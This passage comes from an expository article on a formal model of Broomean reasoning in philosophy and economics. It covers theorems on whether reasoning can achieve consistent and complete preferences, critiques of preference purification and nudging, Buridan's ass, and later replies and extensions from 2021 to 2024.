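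In the Broomean model, Savage could have formed the new preference by reasoning, but he could not have given up the old one that way. He admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original preferences. It is hard to say whether this means he still had the old preference or only an inclination that resembled it.

### Why gaps are hard to fill

In the completeness requirement for tea and coffee, the set *U* contains a preference for tea, a preference for coffee, and indifference. According to part (a) of Theorem 3, some reasoning system achieves all of a theory's completeness requirements. The system used in the proof has, for each *U*, a rule with no premises that always produces one particular attitude from that set, such as "always prefer tea to coffee".

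This rule is arbitrary, and it can make consistent preferences inconsistent. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to water and water to tea, and has not yet compared tea with coffee. Her preferences are consistent, but if she follows the rule, she comes to prefer tea to coffee, and her preferences form a cycle. "Always prefer coffee to tea" would create a cycle for someone who prefers tea to water and water to coffee. "Always be indifferent between tea and coffee" would make both people's preferences inconsistent.

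Part (b) generalizes this. An attitude is *falsifiable* if adding it would make some consistent constitution inconsistent. The example shows that the preference for tea over coffee is falsifiable, and in any plausible theory almost every attitude is. By part (b), if all the attitudes in *U* are falsifiable, no system that preserves consistency achieves the requirement.

The proof supposes that some such system *S* does achieve it:

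1. Take a person with no attitudes at all. Since *S* achieves the requirement for everyone, she must end up with some attitude *m* from *U*.
2. She derived *m* from nothing, so anyone else who follows *S* will derive it too. Rules never require an attitude to be absent, so having more attitudes cannot stop a person from applying them.
3. Now take any consistent constitution *C*. Since *S* preserves consistency, *C*|*S* is consistent. It contains both *C* and *m*, so adding *m* to *C* cannot have made it inconsistent.
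4. This is true for every consistent *C*, so *m* is not falsifiable, although all the attitudes in *U* were supposed to be.

The falsifiability condition matters in a few trivial cases. For example, R5, read literally, requires a comparison of tea with itself. Every rational person is indifferent between tea and tea, so this attitude is not falsifiable, and a rule that always produces it is safe.

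Theorem 3 allows reasoning to fill many gaps. The woman who prefers coffee to water and water to tea can derive a preference for coffee over tea by transitivity. But no system of reasoning can fill that gap whatever attitudes she starts with and also never cause a conflict. If her other attitudes don't bear on tea and coffee, she has nothing to reason from.

Dietrich and colleagues doubt that this is a failure of rationality. They find it strange that rationality should require her to rank the two drinks when nothing in her mind favours any particular ranking. Some writers reply that a person with gaps in her preferences is open to a money pump, just as someone with circular preferences is. Infante and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who never trades away what she has. She will never pay for a series of swaps, yet no single ranking explains her choices, because what she ends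 up with depends on what she started with.

### "Reasoning error" and the inner rational agent

The theorems are relevant to a common assumption in behavioural economics, that people would have consistent and complete preferences if they thought carefully enough. Infante and colleagues, including Sugden, had already criticised it three years before the 2019 model.

One of their examples is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. They gave some students a coffee mug each and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were in effect deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. A likely explanation is that people pay more attention to losses than to gains. Infante and colleagues accept that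 there is no good reason for such a difference, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Advocates of nudging need an answer to questions like this. The best known, Thaler and Cass Sunstein, want to steer people towards choices that are better by those people's own standards. To identify these choices, they ask what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce complete preferences that do not depend on context. They don't think System 2 can be this agent either, because the automatic processes of System 1 evolved earlier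 and there is no obvious reason why a later addition should be able to make all decisions by itself.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence and self-control. If SuperReasoner's reasoning leads him to conclude that fruit is better, the display will not affect his choice. But if everything he knows and values leaves the comparison open, he has no preference, only an inclination towards whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by following that inclination.

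The weak point of this argument is its assumption that perfect reasoning could leave the comparison open, but Theorem 3 makes this easier to accept. A person who has reached *C*|*S*, like SuperReasoner, has made no mistakes in applying her rules. She may still lack a ranking, and a rule that guaranteed her one could make her inconsistent. Dietrich and colleagues therefore suggest that context-dependent choices may be evidence of incomplete preferences rather than error.

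In some cases, "error" is the right word. Infante and colleagues mention energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. Many customers fail to pick the cheapest, although presumably they would all rather pay less. These customers already have the preference they need, and only have to work out which tariff satisfies it.

### Giving up complete preferences

If incomplete preferences are not irrational, choice theorists could stop requiring completeness. Hausman takes this position. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some alternatives. He treats completeness as a "boundary condition" on rational choice, because people who cannot compare two options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. But he keeps transitivity. Following Broome, he argues that if preferences are judgements about what is better,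 transitivity is part of the logic of the word "better".

This would be a major change for economists, because the standard utility function gives each option a number for its place in a person's ranking, so every option needs a place. It would also solve only part of the problem. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that a plausible theory could drop every requirement of this kind, since a person who ranks two options equally at the top still has to intend one of them. Theorem 2 shows that reasoning cannot achieve consistency either, and hardly anyone would want to give up consistency requirements.

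Keeping completeness would not make preference purification work either. Infante and colleagues point out that SuperReasoner might then have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. An economist might have no way to discover which preference he would invent, and it could hardly count as one that Joe had all along.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, develops a similar argument while granting that rationality requires complete and transitive preferences. Imagine someone choosing between three flats:

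| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever flat is better on more counts, she prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. Rationality requires her to break this cycle, but her desires for space, a short commute and nature may not determine how. Thoma thinks that defenders of purification can say that purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given her desires, without believing in an inner rational agent. The fallacy is to infer from "she ought to have precise preferences" that there are particular precise preferences she ought to have. Until she settles on particular preferences, there may be no precise fact about which flat is best for her.

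### What depends on Broome's idea of reasoning

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that rational choice theory and behavioural social science face a serious problem, but only if Broome is right about reasoning. If people can reason from and towards the absence of attitudes, the two negative theorems no longer apply. A person could then drop an attitude because it conflicts with others, or form one because it is missing.

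She would still have to be careful about the order in which she reasons. Suppose the woman who prefers coffee to water and water to tea also has the rule "if you have no attitude about tea and coffee, prefer tea". Her preferences become cyclic if she applies this rule right away. She avoids this by applying transitivity first, because she then comes to prefer coffee to tea and the rule no longer applies.

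Dietrich and colleagues also consider an intermediate view, on which conscious reasoning cannot handle absences but unconscious reasoning can. People could then reason their way to rationality only by giving up conscious control over part of the process. Dietrich and colleagues are reluctant to call these unconscious processes reasoning, since any mental change might then count.

The case against "reasoning error" depends much less on Broome. Neither Infante and colleagues nor Thoma assumes that reasoning can only add attitudes. Suppose the woman whose preferences among three drinks form a circle could drop a preference through reasoning. Dropping any one of the three would restore consistency, and her other attitudes might not favour dropping one rather than another. An economist who wanted to nudge her towards the drink she would have chosen without error would still not know which drink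 that was.

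## Objections and extensions, 2021 to 2024

### Buridan's ass

In 2019, Dietrich and colleagues left open a problem raised by the story of Buridan's ass, in which an ass standing halfway between two identical bales of hay cannot decide between them and starves.

In their version, the ass believes its options are to go left, go right or starve. It prefers each bale to starving and is indifferent between the bales. Economic enkrasia (R8) therefore requires it to intend to go left or to intend to go right. It has neither intention, and starving is the only outcome that can happen without one.

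Broome thinks Buridan's ass can reason its way out. It can have one rule that leads from its present attitudes to an intention to go left, and another from the same attitudes to an intention to go right. He holds that "there is room for choice in reasoning", so the ass is free to follow either rule. But in the model, a reasoner applies its rules until none would add anything. After forming the intention to go left, the ass still has all the premises of the other rule, so it also forms the intention to go right. It then violates R7, which forbids conflicting intentions, and reasoning cannot remove either intention. Dietrich and colleagues remark that conflicting intentions might be about as bad for the ass as having none.

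An ass with only the first rule would avoid this unless it already intended to go right. Theorem 4 shows that no other set of rules solves the problem. It concerns *conditional-completeness requirements*, which are unified requirements ("if all of *P*, then at least one of *U*") where *U* is non-empty.

An attitude outside *P* is *falsifiable given P* if some consistent constitution containing *P* would become inconsistent when that attitude is added. By part (a) of the theorem, some reasoning system achieves all of a theory's conditional-completeness requirements. By part (b), no consistency-preserving system achieves such a requirement if every attitude in *U* is falsifiable given *P*.

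The argument for Theorem 3 also works here from a different starting point. Suppose an ass has only the attitudes in *P* (its preferences, its indifference and its belief about its options). A system that achieves R8 must give it one of the two intentions, say to go left. Rules cannot depend on the absence of an attitude, so the system gives the same intention to every ass that has *P*, including one that already intends to go right. Reasoning then makes that ass inconsistent, although it was consistent before.

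Dietrich and colleagues considered some repairs. A rule could produce the intention to go right only if the ass does not intend to go left, but then the ass would be reasoning from the absence of an intention. The rule could instead start from the ass's belief that it intends nothing yet, but then the ass would need beliefs about its own mind. They thought the most Broomean answer was perhaps to let the ass form both intentions and rely on an automatic process to remove one, in which case reasoning alone would not save the ass.

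### Choosing a way to Venice

Dietrich and Staras returned to the problem in *Synthese* in 2022, using an example adapted from Broome. A woman intends to visit Venice and believes that she can get there only by boat or by train, and that the two are equally good. Dietrich and Staras accept Broome's view that she can reason in the ordinary way to an intention to take either one. They ask what then stops her from reasoning to the other intention as well, and describe four possible accounts.

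On the first account, she reasons only to a broad intention: "So, I shall take a boat or a train." Something later narrows it down, just as a left-handed shopper who intends to buy a bottle of wine may end up intending to buy the one on the left. If this happens automatically, she does not select the boat by reasoning, but if she narrows it down by reasoning, she faces the original problem again. She might choose without reasoning, but she would presumably base that choice on the same attitudes, and Dietrich and Staras leave open how it would differ from reasoning. They also think people often form a specific intention directly, without forming a broad one first.

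On the second account, she reasons from her three attitudes and from the absence of either intention. Once she intends to take a boat, she can no longer reason to an intention to take the train, because one of the intentions is now present. This would work, but Broome's picture does not allow reasoning from the absence of an attitude.

The third account is probably the closest to Broome's view. The traveller's three attitudes are enough for her to reach either conclusion, but once she intends to take a boat, this intention comes to mind whenever she starts to reason again. The conclusion "So, I shall take a train" then no longer seems right to her, and she breaks off with "Oh, I already intend to take a boat." This assumes that she always remembers in time. Broome's forgetful shopper gives us reason to doubt that people always do. He still intends to shop on Thursday, but if asked he would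 say Friday, so he could easily form a second intention while planning his week.

The fourth account adds a premise. Dietrich and Staras doubt Broome's claim that the agent can reason correctly from her original attitudes alone, because she could then reason correctly to both intentions, one after the other. They suggest that she also needs something like the belief that she does not yet intend either. She can get this belief by introspection, which they treat as observing her own mind rather than inference. Her conclusion makes the belief false, and she may then lose it automatically. This account is a problem for Broome, who wanted even a child without the concept of belief to be able to reason. Seemingly, a child without the concept of intention could not reason her way to one of two equally good sweets.

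Dietrich and Staras's formal model is neutral between the four accounts and represents only the result. An *indeterministic reasoning rule* is a pair (*P*, *K*), where *K* is a non-empty set of possible conclusions. It changes a constitution *C* into

*C*⁺ = *C* ∪ {*k*} for any one *k* ∈ *K*, if *P* ⊆ *C* and *K* ∩ *C* = ∅,

and otherwise leaves *C* as it is. For the trip to Venice, *K* contains the two intentions. The woman gains one of them, and the rule then no longer applies.

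The condition *K* ∩ *C* = ∅ refers to an absence, so anyone who literally followed a rule with this condition would be reasoning in a way Broome excludes. Dietrich and Staras call the rule "a metaphor or shorthand for a complex psychological process", and none of their four accounts literally contains it.

The same condition keeps Theorem 4 from applying to the ass. The argument for the theorem relied on rules that give every ass with the attitudes in *P* the same intention, but the rule (*P*, {*left*, *right*}) adds no intention if the ass already intends to go to one of the bales. Under R1 to R8, this rule never makes a consistent ass inconsistent, because an ass to which it applies must intend to go to one bale or the other in order to be rational, and its other attitudes are compatible with either intention.

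Dietrich and Staras also conclude that a reasoner sometimes has to go beyond what her attitudes entail, whereas philosophers often picture an ideal reasoner as someone who has every attitude that her other attitudes entail. The woman's attitudes entail neither the intention to take a boat nor the intention to take a train, since she could rationally form either, but she has to form one to get to Venice. Dietrich and Staras think that reasoning with beliefs generally involves no such choice, because beliefs aim to match the world.

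### Can an argument remove a belief?

In *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)* (*Noûs*, 2021), Drucker argues against Broome's thesis, on which Theorem 2 depends, that reasoning cannot end in the absence of an attitude. His main premise, which he calls Argumentalism, is that people can reason to any change in attitude that they can express with the conclusion of an argument that convinces them.

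In his main example, a woman finds a bear's footprints in a store. She thinks the only bear for miles around lives at the local zoo, so she concludes that the zoo's bear broke in. Then she remembers that the local circus has a bear too and concludes that the intruder "didn't necessarily" come from the zoo. She has given up her belief about the zoo's bear without coming to believe that the circus bear did it.

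This example avoids the problem with "So, I don't believe the climate is not warming", where the speaker only reports something about her own mind. In Drucker's view, a speaker expresses an attitude with a sentence if, by the rules of the language, she would be insincere to utter it while knowing that the attitude didn't cause her to do so. He extends this to the lack of an attitude. If the woman knew she was still convinced that the zoo's bear did it, she would be insincere to say that the intruder didn't necessarily come from the zoo. So she expresses her lack of belief, even though her sentence is about a bear and not about her own mind.

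Drucker also has good grounds for calling this reasoning. The woman could replace "so" with "therefore" or "hence". Her loss of belief is based on the existence of the circus bear. Others can judge whether that is a good basis, and can hold her responsible for how she reasoned. The philosopher Paul Boghossian identifies reasoning by these features, which are also present when someone reasons her way to a new belief.

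Drucker argues that rationality cannot require consistency if only automatic processes can rid a person of contradictory beliefs. It could no more require her to lose one of those beliefs than to digest her food in a certain way.

Much depends on what "not necessarily" means. Someone could use it to admit a remote possibility while still believing the zoo's bear was responsible. Drucker recognises this and suggests that the phrase probably requires a significant number of relevant possibilities in which another animal did it.

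Dietrich and colleagues reply to Drucker in *Abstract rationality* with a simpler case. Suppose a man believes that it is raining, and an argument convinces him that it is not. He gains one belief and loses another, and Drucker would say that he expresses both changes when he states his conclusion, "It does not rain." But in Broome's sense, a sentence expresses its content, which here is only what the man has come to believe. So he gains the new belief by explicit reasoning and loses the old one automatically. Dietrich and colleagues want to keep conscious control separate from automatic change because they find the distinction useful in philosophy, economics and psychology, where it corresponds to the one between System 2 and System 1. They acknowledge that the two processes can interact in ways their model does not represent.

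This reply works better for the rain than for the bear. The man gains a belief that contradicts his old one, so it is natural to treat the loss of the old belief as a side effect. The woman gains no contradictory belief, but Dietrich and colleagues could say that she gains a belief about what is possible, which automatically removes her old one. That assumes her conclusion states something she believes, whereas some philosophers of language think sentences about what is possible only express the speaker's uncertainty.

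The reply also depends on people having more control over gaining a belief than over losing one. In both cases, a person considers some premises and finds that a conclusion seems right to her, and it isn't obvious that she controls one outcome more than the other. Theorem 2 is still true of explicit reasoning in Broome's sense, but it is much less of a threat to consistency requirements if people have as much control over losing beliefs as over gaining them.

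### Consistency, completeness and closedness of a whole mind

*Abstract rationality* came out online in 2023 and in the March 2024 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. In it, Dietrich and colleagues turn from individual requirements to three properties of a whole constitution. Given a theory of rationality *T*, a constitution *C* is

- *consistent*, as before, if some rational constitution contains *C*,
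- *complete* if *C* contains some rational constitution, and
- *closed* if *C* contains every attitude that it *entails*, meaning every attitude that belongs to all the rational constitutions containing *C*.

A constitution is complete if it is rational or could become rational just by losing attitudes. Consistency is defined the same way, except that the constitution gains attitudes instead of losing them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and also coffee to tea is inconsistent, but she may be complete, since dropping one preference could make her rational.

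The 2019 paper had already shown that a constitution is consistent exactly when it satisfies all of *T*'s consistency requirements. Dietrich and colleagues now prove the corresponding results for completeness and closedness, as long as *T* counts at least one constitution as rational.

The proof for completeness has two directions. If *C* is not complete, every rational constitution has some attitude outside *C*, so *T* requires people to hold at least one such attitude, and *C* violates this completeness requirement. Conversely, if *C* contains a rational constitution, *C* has an attitude from every unavoidable set, because that constitution does.

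The 2019 results about reasoning carry over. At least one reasoning system makes every constitution closed while preserving consistency, but no system makes every constitution consistent, so none makes every constitution rational. Nor can any system make every constitution complete while preserving consistency. The exceptions are trivial, such as a theory on which it is rational to have every possible attitude at once. Dietrich and colleagues call the message "gloomy, though quite 'Broomean'".

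Someone who is consistent, complete and closed may still not be rational. Dietrich and colleagues call a theory *classical* if it can be built from a notion of consistency, a notion of completeness and a notion of closedness. In a classical theory, a constitution with all three properties is rational. They note that not every theory is classical. They do not discuss Buridan's ass, but it follows from their definitions that this case shows the theory given by R1 to R8 is not classical.

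Suppose that going left, going right and starving are the only options. The ass has all the preferences and indifferences described above, in both directions where R3 requires it, and is also indifferent between each option and that same option. It believes that all three options are open, and it intends nothing.

- It is consistent, because it would become rational by adding an intention to go left.
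- It is complete, because it would become rational by losing its belief about which options are open. R8 would then no longer require it to intend anything.
- It is closed. Only two rational constitutions contain its attitudes, one with an added intention to go left and the other with an added intention to go right. The only attitudes they share are those the ass already has.

So the ass satisfies every consistency, completeness and closedness requirement of the theory, including the derived ones, but violates R8. The sample axioms in *Abstract rationality* include nothing like R8, and they define a classical theory.

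### Completeness by choice

Dietrich and colleagues add that their negative result about completeness would no longer hold if reasoning included the indeterministic rules from 2022, because people could then reason to completeness.

The obvious rule for this is not safe. For tea and coffee, the rule has no premises, and *K* contains the three possible comparisons. The woman who prefers coffee to water and water to tea could still use it to form a preference for tea over coffee, which would make her preferences cyclic, unless she applied transitivity first.

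Careful ordering is not always enough. Suppose someone intends to have tea, believes that tea and coffee are the only drinks available, and has not compared them. Her attitudes are consistent and do not entail any particular comparison between the two drinks. If she uses the rule to form a preference for coffee, R8 requires her to intend to have coffee, but R7 forbids her from intending to have both.

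In each case she could have made a safe choice. Such a choice is always available if her attitudes are consistent, because some rational constitution then contains them, and she can choose all her new attitudes from that constitution. So the claim is right in the sense that she can reach completeness without becoming inconsistent, but the rule does not ensure that she will.

Stranger rules would ensure that a consistent reasoner becomes fully rational, at least if there are only finitely many possible attitudes. For each consistent constitution *C*, let *K* contain every attitude outside *C* that could be added to it consistently, and give her the rule (*C*, *K*). If her constitution is *C*, she stays consistent whichever member of *K* she adopts. If she has all of *C* and something more, and is still consistent, she already has a member of *K*, so this rule does not apply and she uses the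 one for her actual constitution. She continues until she can add nothing more without becoming inconsistent. Some rational constitution then contains all her attitudes. If it contained any others, she could still add them, so it must be her own constitution, and she is fully rational.

These rules would resolve even the case of Buridan's ass, but nobody could reason with them. There is one for every consistent state of mind, and each applies only if the person lacks every other attitude she could consistently add. The traveller to Venice, by contrast, only had to notice whether she already had one of two intentions. The rules work because they allow reasoning from absent attitudes, not because they leave the person free to choose which attitude to add. A rule that required the same absences but always added the same safe attitude would work just as well.

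### Who has taken up the model

The model's own authors wrote most of the work that builds on it: the paper on Savage, *Reasoning in attitudes* and *Abstract rationality*. Broome gave them extensive feedback on the original paper and also commented on *Reasoning in attitudes*.

Drucker, the main outside critic, argues against Broome's informal thesis rather than the model. He cites the 2019 paper in a note for noticing that Broome's views create a problem for consistency requirements.

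Other philosophers have discussed Broome's account without referring to the model. Boghossian, Garrett Cullity, Philip Pettit and Nicholas Southwood published papers on it in 2016, before the model appeared. In *Responses*, Broome answers four more commentators, Fernando Rudy, Daniel Fogal, Alex Worsnip and Carlos Nuñez, who also write about his book. Dietrich and colleagues hoped to open Broome's theory to choice theorists, behavioural economists and logicians, but there is little sign so far that economists outside the group have used or challenged the model.
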